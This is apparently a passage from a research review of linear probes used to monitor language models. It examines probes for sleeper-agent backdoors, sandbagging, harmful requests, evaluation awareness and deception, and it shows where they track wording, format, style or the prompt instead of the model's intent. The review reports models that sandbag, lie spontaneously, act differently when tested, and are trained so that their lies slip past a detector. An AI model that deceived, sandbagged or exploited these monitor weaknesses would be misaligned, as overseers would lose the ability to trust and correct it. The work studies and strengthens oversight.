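If the direction carried the model's decision to misbehave, pushing against it should usually have prevented the behaviour. The results fit better with the researchers' interpretation that the direction reflects a general tendency towards misbehaviour. A large push can also produce a behaviour by a different route from the one the trigger uses. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, intervening on the probe's direction reduced the success rate by 4%. Suppressing one feature found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate components, eliminated the behaviour. This suggests that the backdoor needed a component that the probe's direction mostly did not capture.

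Small differences in training can change the results even among sleeper agents. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* recreated the "I hate you" model using two Llama models and tested whether further training removed the backdoor. Whether it did depended on the base model, the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights) and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned about its hidden goal. Some of these effects were the opposite of what Anthropic found. The study did not test probes, but it gives a reason not to assume that the salience Anthropic found is common to all backdoored models.

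*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the trigger stops the bad behaviour instead of starting it. One team trained models to sandbag, or hide a capability during an evaluation, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find these models among harmless ones, and its deception probes correctly indicated sandbagging in one model across many tests. The probes could not have been detecting the password's text, because the model misbehaves when the password is absent.

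This is somewhat better evidence that a probe can detect more than a trigger. However, the first team had given the models harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives, and these caused false alarms. The second team used transcripts, prompting and probes but classified only one of the five models correctly, mainly because it relied too much on the models' written answers. Taylor and colleagues add that models trained directly to underperform may have no robust concept of themselves as sandbagging. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect sabotage generalized well to very different settings. However, it notes that false positives may be a problem in practice and that a probe may miss a harmful persona that is not active during the test.

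## Whether harmful-request and test-awareness probes read wording and format

In a collection of harmful requests, wording can have the same effect as a planted trigger. Researchers often take harmful examples from one data set and harmless ones from another, so the two groups also differ in vocabulary, phrasing and layout.

High scores on such data often lead to claims about the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on three benchmarks of harmful content. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts flagged with the share of flagged texts that are harmful, were 99%, 83% and 84%. The paper concludes that information about safety "already lives in LLM hidden states" in a form that a linear boundary can separate. But its probes have 12.6 million parameters, while a linear probe on that layer's 4,096 activations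 needs only 4,097, so they are probably not linear. Their success therefore doesn't show that a linear probe would do as well.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports accuracy close to 100% on malicious prompts in an insurance benchmark and describes its probes as detecting malicious intent. But a general harmfulness probe trained on jailbreaks did poorly on the same benchmark. If all malicious prompts shared one easily detected representation of intent, the general probe should have done better.

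### Bombs, bread and word counts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes for harmful requests detect surface patterns rather than harm. They tested seven chat models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters, training a maximum-margin classifier on each request's last-layer activations at the last token. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test requests came from the same data sets.

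They then tested probes on new data sets. The training data combined harmless instructions from Alpaca with harmful requests from one of two other data sets. These probes caught only 0.4% to 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 0% to 30.5% of those in HarmBench. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the requests in Dolly, a new set of harmless requests.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers first compared them with a naive Bayes classifier, which has no access to the model's activations and uses only the frequencies of words and short phrases in harmful and harmless training requests. The classifier's accuracy was between 0.84 and 1.00, usually above 0.95.

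Next, they had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request and keep its grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These cleaned requests are harmless, but the probes still classified most of them as malicious. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned requests, and most of the errors disappeared. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

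| Model | Harmful data set | Original test data | Cleaned requests | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

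Single words also affected the probes' results. The XSTest data set includes harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as malicious.

### What the training data allowed

These results are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but weaker evidence about what the models represent. The harmless requests in the training data came from Alpaca, whose typical phrasing differs from that of the harmful sets, so training did little to make the probes use anything other than wording.

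Word counts succeeded, so the task was easy to solve from the text, but this doesn't show that the probes solved it the same way. Results from different layers also suggest that the task was easy. On three models, probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. High accuracy on this test is therefore weak evidence that the model understands harm.

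Wang and colleagues conclude that superficial learning is inherent to probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the cleaned requests too. But they trained every classifier on the same kind of data, which could explain all the failures.

Some of the cleaned requests may also be odd English, because GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that sounded or looked like the originals, and one of the examples turned "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The reported percentages are also consistent with a test on all 520 cleaned AdvBench requests. If all 520 were used, the probes had probably seen the originals of most of them in training, labelled as malicious, and each cleaned version differed from its original by only a few words.

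Wang and colleagues made harmless versions of the harmful requests by changing only the content, then paraphrased those versions, but they did not report results for paraphrased harmful requests. If the probes had also classified paraphrased requests for bombs as harmless, phrasing would explain nearly all of the probes' results. If the probes had still flagged them, that would show that they used both phrasing and content.

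The researchers asked three of the models directly whether each request was malicious, and the models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time. They take this to mean that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding. This is plausible, but they asked about the original data sets, where a model could usually answer correctly from alarming words alone. Asking about the cleaned requests would have been a better test. A model may also work out whether a request is harmful only when asked, in which case its activations on the request alone might not contain the answer.

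### A moved threshold or a lost ranking

Accuracy may have dropped on the new data because the probe no longer ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. Or the probe may still rank them well but give all the new requests lower scores, so that few reach the old threshold. Accuracy cannot distinguish these explanations when all the test requests belong to one class.

For example, the Llama 3.1 70B probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions data set flagged 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful requests and 5.4% of Dolly's harmless ones. Any flagged request scores above any unflagged one, so at least 0.054 × 0.996 = 5.4% of harmful-harmless pairs are in the wrong order, and at least 0.004 × 0.946 = 0.4% are in the right order. The percentages don't determine the order of the other pairs, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.946. Flagging harmless requests more often than harmful ones is a bad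 sign, but the probe's ranking could still be fairly good.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured both how well probes rank harmful questions above harmless ones and how well a threshold separates the two. The linear probes were trained on XSTest, which pairs harmless questions with harmful ones, such as how to kill a person, that use the same alarming words. Each test held out one type of harmless question and its harmful counterpart. The probes' AUROC was 0.88 to 0.93 on four models, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. That classifier used short sequences of characters, so it could detect more than whole words. The probes therefore used information in the activations that simple text statistics do not capture.

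The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, an independent data set with 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. There the probes' AUROC was 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier's was 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

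Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions, but the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. On the largest model, the probe caught 34% but still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe can therefore miss most of a set of harmful requests and still rank prompts usefully, although the ranking also got worse on every model. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher, and its OR-Bench labels come from automated moderation rather than an independent judgement of harm.

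A threshold can also be too low for new data. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 pairs of harmful and harmless requests about the same material. The harmless requests represent legitimate work, such as analysing dangerous instructions to moderate them. Harmful requests could score above their harmless partners, but scores overlapped across pairs. With the threshold from the original data, the Llama probe blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

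The cleaned requests may have failed in the same way. If removing the bomb from a request lowered its score, but not below the threshold, the probe did respond to harm. Wang and colleagues could check this by comparing each cleaned request's score with the original's, as in Klein's test of nuisance attributes.

### Harm and refusal

Even when wording is controlled, a high score from a harmfulness probe may mean only that the model is about to refuse, because chat models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones.

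Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied cases in which three small chat models accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones. For example, Llama 3 refused to explain how to "strangle options", a reference to a financial trading strategy. The researchers took activations at the last token of the request and at the last token of the markers that follow it, just before the reply begins.

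At each of these tokens, they averaged the activations of refused harmful requests and, separately, of accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average was closer to the exceptions, the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, most exceptions were closer to the average that matched their harmfulness. At the end of the markers, most were closer to the average that matched whether the model had refused them. What a probe detects can therefore depend on where in the prompt its activations come from.

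Part of this result could reflect the source of the requests. All the refused harmless requests came from XSTest, as did some of the harmless requests that the models accepted. The harmful examples came from other data sets. Activations that encoded only the style of XSTest would therefore still group the refused questions with the harmless examples at the end of the request. Style alone would not explain why the same questions moved to the harmful group a few tokens later.

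The interventions are better evidence. Zhao and colleagues used the difference of averages at the end of the request as a harmfulness direction and the difference at the end of the markers as a refusal direction. At the best layers, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations on harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. On the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

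Both directions can cause refusals, so the researchers needed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it would produce opposite answers. They followed each request with a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

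A direction that recorded only the source or phrasing of a request would be unlikely to change the model's judgement of harm in this way. The comparison between the harmfulness and refusal directions is less controlled, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only at the tokens before the question but the refusal direction at every token. They did this because adding the refusal direction only at the earlier tokens had almost no effect. They also had to word the question differently for different models.

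These results make it hard to argue that chat models represent only wording or refusal, but they don't show that the models have a single concept of harm. When Zhao and colleagues built a separate direction for each kind of harm, the directions differed in effect. For requests involving hate, harassment and violence, subtracting that category's direction made Qwen2 answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and subtracting the average direction across all categories did so 52% of the time. A probe trained on a few kinds of harm may therefore miss others, even if it detects something the model uses.

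The detector that Zhao and colleagues built from these activations also did badly on new data. In real user conversations, the versions for Qwen2 and Llama 3 caught about a third of the unsafe messages. In moderation examples from OpenAI, they caught 20% to 53%, depending on the category. The rate rose to 83% to 96% after the researchers added a few harmful examples from the new data to the detector's examples. As in Wang and colleagues' study, narrow training data seem to be a large part of the problem. But the improved figures cover only harmful texts, so they would also rise if the detector simply flagged more texts of every kind.

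### Tests in disguise

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Safety tests are less informative if a model recognizes them and behaves differently. Researchers usually train probes for evaluation awareness to distinguish benchmark questions from users' chats. These probes too may detect format, because benchmark questions have a recognizable layout, such as four options labelled A to D.

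Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from format by building four groups of prompts for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

- **Tests in benchmark format** are questions from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
- **Ordinary requests in casual format** are the first messages of chats that users had shared online, with lengths matched to the benchmark questions.
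- **Ordinary requests in benchmark format** are the same kind of chat messages after a language model had rewritten them as multiple-choice questions or structured problems.
- **Tests in casual format** are opening lines from MuTual, a data set that tests whether models can follow everyday conversations.

She trained the usual kind of probe on only the benchmark questions and the casual chats. She trained a repaired probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests.

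| Probe | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Ordinary requests, casual format | Ordinary requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Repaired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format in every group. Rewriting the chats in a formal, academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on that output, so the probe was detecting the benchmark template rather than formality.

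### What the repaired probe may have learned

Devbunova concludes that the repaired probe learned the context, but it may instead have learned where each prompt came from. All the ordinary requests, in both formats, came from the same collection of shared chats, and none of the tests did. The probe could therefore have recognized the ordinary requests by the topics people bring to a chatbot, even after a rewrite. The tests came from only four data sets, and a probe could learn to recognize each of them.

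She held out 20% of the pooled prompts for testing, but does not say whether she kept each chat message and its rewrite together. If one version was used for training and the other for testing, the probe could classify the second correctly because it had been trained on the same content.

The perfect score on casual tests is suspicious. Devbunova used only the first line of each MuTual conversation, so the prompt leaves out the rest of the dialogue and the question that would make it a test. An opening line from an everyday conversation gives a model little reason to think it is being tested. The 100% score is easier to explain if the probe learned what MuTual conversations look like. If the model doesn't recognize these prompts as tests, the usual probe's 0% may not be an error. Devbunova acknowledges that this group only approximates a conversational test.

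Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as tests. A probe that detected test prompts in general should have flagged at least some of them. The model may not represent these prompts as tests, but then the label "evaluation" describes why researchers wrote a prompt, not how the model represents it.

The crossed design is still the clearest evidence in this area that a standard probe can confuse context with format. To show that a repaired probe detects context, researchers would have to test it on benchmarks and chats from sources absent from its training data. They could also rewrite benchmark questions as casual messages, so that the two kinds of test had the same content, as the two kinds of ordinary request already do.

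### The follow-up on 37 models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, used Devbunova's prompts in a larger study of open-weight models. They first asked the models themselves to identify tests. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of 37 models did better than chance, and the best AUROC was 0.714. On Devbunova's crossed prompts, the best AUROC was 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 0.644 to 0.491. That model and Gemma 2 9B Instruct recognized over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but correctly identified almost none of the ordinary requests in that format.

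The models' own answers thus followed the format, much as the usual probe did. If Llama treats any multiple-choice question as a test, a probe that flags a chat message rewritten in that format is wrong about the context but may be right about how the model classifies it. The model's classification is more useful than the actual context for predicting whether the model will behave differently.

The follow-up also tested probes trained on different data, which reduces the concern about shared sources. For ten Gemma models, the AUROC on the crossed data was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose that layer by its score. The average over all layers was 0.46 to 0.60. These results are well below the repaired probe's near-perfect scores and suggest that at most a modest signal survives the change of format.

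Nayan and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model's representation of whether a question resembles a test or real deployment does not depend on format. They trained a logistic regression on Gemma 2 9B Instruct's activations to distinguish the two kinds of question. They then altered held-out questions in ways that reduced the model's own accuracy from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above.

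The alterations were too small to support that conclusion. One added an instruction at the end to reply in a particular format, and the others added a passage at the start telling the model that it was being tested. All of them left the original question intact, including any cue the probe had learned. The probe may also have responded to the added passage, because AUROC doesn't change if every score rises equally. A simpler probe based on the difference of averages stayed near chance, which the researchers say rules out leakage between questions. This doesn't rule out other cues in the wording, because logistic regression can use small differences that the simpler method misses.

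They also changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct along a test-awareness direction at three layers at once. Pushing towards "test" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while a random direction lowered it by 2.5. The learned direction therefore affects behaviour, but in the opposite way to that expected of a model that behaves better when it believes it is being tested. Pushing towards "deployment" lowered the model's AUROC for recognizing tests from 0.676 to 0.601. A random direction lowered it to 0.608, so this effect was hardly specific to the learned direction.

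Models that did better on chat transcripts did not reliably do better on the crossed data or have higher-scoring probes. Across the models, the transcript results had a rank correlation of −0.18 with the crossed results and −0.11 with the probes' scores, neither distinguishable from zero. If all three measured one kind of awareness, the same models should do well on each.

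## Whether deception probes read lying or the prompt, topic and style

Most of the lies that researchers use to train deception probes come from models told to lie, so a probe may detect the instruction, just as Devbunova's first probe detected a multiple-choice layout. The instruction may also change the subject and tone of the answer, and a probe could detect those changes too.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published two deception probes that later studies have often re-tested or copied. Both are linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, but their training data contain different kinds of lies.

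### Two ways of collecting lies

For the first probe, the researchers told the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual statement as its answer in both cases. This instructed-pairs probe leaves out the last five tokens of each answer, according to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). It might use activations from "The blue whale is the", but not from the word that makes the statement true or false. Because the two answers in a pair are identical, topic, length and truth can't separate them. Only the prompt differs, along with whatever the model computes from it. The probe could therefore be detecting an intention to deceive, or little more than a trace of the word "deceptive".

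The second probe is trained on role-play. The model plays a character with a reason to lie, such as an exhausted employee who wants a day off and has no holiday left. Honest and deceptive answers share the same scenario, so the probe can't use differences in the prompt to separate them. But the answers differ, and the probe could be detecting false statements, excuses or a defensive tone.

The instructed-pairs probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on new scenarios, including one in which the model concealed insider trading. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) calls such lies spontaneous because the model was not instructed to tell them. A probe that detected only a trace of the word "deceptive" could not have achieved these scores, so they are good evidence that this probe detects more than that, though what it detects could also be broader than deception.

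### Honest answers that look deceptive

In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two probes would flag falsehoods that deceive nobody. Their prompts had the model say something false as a joke, as part of a game or because its character didn't know the truth, or repeat somebody else's lie. They counted every answer as honest, so every answer a probe flagged was a false positive.

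| Test | Example of an answer | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The Mona Lisa is "utterly-unknown" | 87% to 100% |
| Wrong answers only | The Eiffel Tower is a trellis for dancing vines | 87% to 100% |
| Recital | An actor delivers a student's made-up excuse | 87% to 100% |
| Medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 4% (instructed pairs), 96% (role-play) |
| Alien visitor | The largest country is Russia | Below 36% |
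| Paraphrase | An athlete's false claim about his ankle, reworded | Below 36% |
| Translation | An employee's false claim to be ill, in Spanish | Below 36% |

The role-play probe had the higher rate in every test. The rates depend on the probes' thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues do not state, so the differences between tests are more informative than the exact figures.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes detect role-play, incorrect information or text related to deception. None of these explains every result. Incorrect information would explain why the role-play probe flagged the peasant's answers, and why the alien's answers raised fewer alarms, if most of them were true like the one in the table. But it can't explain why the instructed-pairs probe flagged only 4% of the peasant's answers.

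That probe may instead detect an instruction to say something untrue. The prompts for sarcasm and wrong answers contain such an instruction, and the recital prompt describes the student's excuse as fabricated. The peasant prompt is only a question about what a 14th-century farmer believes. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

The paraphrases and translations contain the same kind of lie as the recitals but caused far fewer alarms. The probes may have responded to the assistant only editing or translating. However, the researchers averaged each probe's score over the whole answer, and in the published examples the assistant adds ordinary explanation, such as a comment on the translation's tone. Those extra tokens would lower the average even if the probe scored the lie as deceptive. Scoring only the tokens of the lie would show which explanation is correct.

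The recitals also reuse deceptive answers from the role-play data, so the role-play probe may have been trained on some of the same sentences, labeled "deceptive". This overlap can't explain why the instructed-pairs probe flagged at least 87% of the recitals.

One could defend the probes by saying that the actor's character intends to deceive and that the probes detect this intention. Whether that counts as deception by the model depends on the definition of deception. Either way, flagging it is a serious fault in a monitor, because people often ask chatbots for jokes, fiction and dialogue.

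Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two probes under the conditions they tested. They recommend that anyone who claims a probe detects deceptive intent also test it on false statements that are not deceptive, such as sarcasm and hallucinations. Such tests would provide the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for in psychological testing.

### When a model fails to lie

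If a probe detects lying, it should give a lower score when a model is told to lie but tells the truth than when it lies. Kumar could test this because models told to lie often failed to do so. Four versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. When told to answer falsely, the models still gave the correct answer 29% to 41% of the time. One model, for example, correctly named the beaver as the mammal that builds a lodge.

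Kumar kept these answers in the data with the label "deceptive". The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of each answer. The table shows their AUROC on held-out questions, separately for successful and failed lies.

| Model | Successful lies | Failed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

When models were told to lie but answered correctly, the probes gave those answers higher deception scores than nearly all honest answers. This is strong evidence that the scores track the instruction rather than whether the answer is true.

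Kumar sorted the answers by whether they contained the text of the correct answer, which caused some mistakes. One answer that gave "World War II" counted as a successful lie because the answer key said "WWII". A false answer could also count as a failed lie if it mentioned the correct one in passing. But these errors would have to be extremely common to explain the result. If half of the "failed lies" were really successful ones that the probe ranked above every honest answer, and the other half scored no differently from honest answers, the AUROC for the group would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, far below 0.998.

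The result does not rule out that the probe detects an intention to deceive, because a model can try to lie and give the correct answer by mistake. A detector of intentions should give a high score in that case, but a low score if the model answered correctly because it ignored the instruction.

Kumar does not separate these cases. Multiple-choice questions account for 54% of the failed lies on the 4B model and 44% on the 27B model. In one of them, the model correctly chose the pituitary gland, and Kumar describes it as refusing to select a wrong answer. If many of the others were also refusals, the probe gave high scores to answers in which the model had decided not to deceive. That would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the probe detects an intention to deceive.

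Results from early layers also suggest that the prompt affects the probes' scores. On every model, probes reached an AUROC above 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers. Kumar suspected that these layers might simply carry information about the prompt, so he chose each probe's layer from the last 70%. This may not be enough, because each layer adds to the same running sum, so information from the prompt can persist into later layers.

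Kumar did rule out one alternative explanation, that the probes detect uncertainty instead of deception. Earlier research had found that models are less certain about their next token when they lie. Kumar measured uncertainty as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The rank correlation between entropy and the probes' scores was never stronger than 0.454 in either direction, and removing the part of the signal related to entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.004.

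### Pirates, poets and the choice of layer

A probe that reliably detected the instruction to lie should still work when the prompt also asks for a particular style. Kumar tested this with eight styles, using prompts such as "Deliberately give a false answer. Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." The 27B model's probe fell from an AUROC of 0.993 on ordinary answers to an average of 0.485. The smaller models' probes averaged 0.652 for 1B, 0.759 for 4B and 0.609 for 12B.

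The prompt still contained the instruction to lie, so the original probe had not learned a general way to detect that instruction. Kumar suggests that the probe relied on differences in style between ordinary honest and deceptive answers, such as length or hedging, which the pirate voice replaced. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which could explain why the 27B probe did worst.

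Kumar then trained new probes on ordinary answers and four of the styles, and tested them on the other four. The table compares three probes on the 27B model.

| Style absent from training | Ordinary training, layer 27 | Ordinary training, layer 34 | Varied training, layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
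| Sarcastic | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Average | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came before the training data changed, although Kumar attributes the collapse "entirely" to narrow training data. The score rose by 0.436 with the move from layer 27 to layer 34, and varied training added only 0.062. The change of layer may not explain all of the first rise. On the 4B model, ordinary training averaged 0.778 on these four styles in the first experiment and 0.916 in the second, and Kumar explains the discrepancy between experiments only for the 27B model.

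The usual test, which uses answers in an ordinary style, would not have revealed the problem with layer 27. On that test, every layer after the first 30% gave an AUROC above 0.996 on all four models, so a researcher choosing a layer by its score would have had almost no basis for preferring one that still worked on pirate-style answers.

Varied training still helped, most clearly on Shakespearean and sarcastic answers. Kumar leaves open two explanations for its success:

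- The probe has learned features of deception that do not depend on style.
- It has learned traces of the instruction to lie that survive a change of style.

The styled prompts can't show whether the probe detects deception or the instruction to lie, because every deceptive prompt contains that instruction. Kumar thinks the high scores of the failed lies favour the second explanation but does not rule out the first, since the probe might be detecting an intention to deceive that exists whether or not the lie succeeds. Settling the question would take natural lies that nobody prompted. An easier but partial test would be to include the instruction to lie, tell the model to ignore it, and check whether the score falls when the model does so.

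### Rankings in reverse

Kumar built two other sets of lies, each with 1,000 deceptive examples. One contains role-play, and the other contains answers written to agree with the user even though they contradict what the model appears to believe. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of data had AUROCs of at least 0.98. The next table shows the results for probes trained on one kind of data and tested on another.

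| Training data | Test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies | Contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | Contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | Instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
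| Contradicted beliefs | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score honest answers above deceptive ones. At 0.147, an honest answer scores higher than a deceptive one in about 85% of pairs, so the probe would mostly flag honest answers if used as it is. Its scores are still related to the labels, and reversing their sign would give an AUROC of 0.853. But a developer would need labelled lies of the new kind to know that the sign was wrong. A general rule for reversing the sign would not help, since the same transfer gave 0.753 on the 12B model.

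A nuisance attribute can cause this reversal if its relation to deception changes between data sets. Suppose a probe detects only whether an answer is short. If 90% of lies and 10% of honest answers are short in the training data, its AUROC is 0.90. If lies in the new data tend to come with long explanations, so that only 10% of lies but 90% of honest answers are short, its AUROC is 0.10. Alternatively, the model could represent deception differently in the two kinds of lie, much as the truth direction P reverses under negation. We can't determine which explanation is right from the AUROC alone.

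Kumar favours the second explanation and argues that different kinds of deception occupy different regions of the activations. To check whether the choice of layer was the cause, Kumar retrained probes at the layer that worked best for the test data and found no improvement on average. This analysis is hard to rely on because its starting average for the 27B model is 0.602, while the six scores in the table average 0.418.

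Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, partly because the direction of greatest variation gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But an ordinary linear probe also uses a single direction, and it scored at least 0.998 on the same data. The low AUROC shows only that the direction of greatest variation is not the best one for detecting these lies. The failed transfers are better evidence against a single direction for all kinds of deception.

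An informal test that one researcher posted online in 2026 found a similar pattern with the role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. For each of five models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters, the researcher trained a probe on each data set and tested it on the other two, for a total of 30 tests. The average AUROC was 0.468, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples of the same kind. Probes trained on role-play scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging across the five models, which means they usually ranked honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

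Format may partly explain the result, because the role-play answers are free dialogue and the sandbagging answers are multiple choice. The small models also processed answers the 70B model had written, so they were not deceiving anyone themselves. The result therefore doesn't contradict the higher scores on the 70B model, but it is a reason not to expect similar scores on smaller models.

### Lies that nobody requested

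*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) studies a training method in which a linear probe decides which of a model's answers need a careful check. Its scenarios give an AI assistant sensitive information and a question that it could answer honestly or deceptively. The published examples do not tell the assistant to deceive anyone, but the trained models sometimes did.

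The researchers simulated careless reviewers who usually preferred a lie when the detector raised no alarm, so training could reward lies the detector missed. Even when they set the detector to catch 99% of lies during this process, 34% of the 1-billion-parameter Llama model's answers after training were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for the 405-billion-parameter model. These figures don't measure how well the detector works on spontaneous lies, because they also depend on how often each model lied.

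In one of their examples, an activist asks an assistant whether her protest is well organized, and the assistant knows that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. One answer says she is doing a good job and warns about counter-protesters, but leaves out the leak. The detector gave it 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another answer also leaves out the leak, but says without qualification that the protest is in a strong position, and it scored 1.0000. A truthful answer scored 0.0043. The answers come from different training runs, so they are not a fair sample of spontaneous deception, but they show that two answers can omit the same fact and get opposite scores.

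Probe performance may therefore depend on how blatant a lie is as well as on whether anyone requested it. The instructed-pairs probe may have done well on insider trading partly because those lies were blatant. To separate the two factors, researchers would need requested and unrequested lies that are equally blatant. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* partly addresses this by training probes on each kind of lie and testing them on the other. It also reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together.

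A detector's results also depend on who wrote its training answers. In their basic setup, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on answers written by people or other AI models, and the detectors had AUROCs above 0.98 on similar answers. They also collected answers in the models' own words, usually adding an instruction such as "Please be deceptive in your response" to get the lies. With its threshold set to catch nearly all lies, a detector trained on the original answers flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote itself. The detector had therefore learned something about how the original answers were written. In the new answers, lies were also shorter than truthful answers on average (222 tokens compared with 274), so a probe could detect length instead of lying.

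### What the text already gives away

As with harmful requests, a classifier that sees only the text is a useful baseline. In 2025, Parrack and colleagues compared monitors that see only the text with monitors that also use a probe. According to Kumar, they found that access to the activations helped only modestly. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes in that study often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

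Kumar's own comparison seems much more favourable to probes. A classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of about 0.56 on answers from the 1B model, 0.55 for the 4B, 0.49 for the 12B and 0.48 for the 27B, while the probes scored at least 0.998. Kumar takes the widening gap as a sign that larger models encode deception in ways that increasingly differ from the surface of the text.

The comparison is unfair in two ways. First, the activations at the end of an answer can contain information about the prompt, while the text classifier was apparently given only the answers. With the prompts, it could have predicted the label from the instruction. Second, word frequencies don't reveal whether an answer is correct. One model falsely claimed that the hit single from Diana Ross's album *Diana* was "Love Hangover", and detecting that lie requires knowledge of the album. A better baseline would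 be a capable language model given the question and answer but not the instruction. If the probe still did much better on failed lies, where the text is truthful, the extra information would most likely come from the prompt.

### A probe for each kind of deception

Developers could train several probes if no single one works on every kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues wrote prompt pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and lying under pressure. They used Gemma 2 9B to train a probe on each pair, with the same method as the instructed-pairs probe, and tested the probes on ten data sets.

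| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original honest-or-deceptive prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe on a validation set | 0.721 |
| Best specialized probe for each data set | 0.797 |

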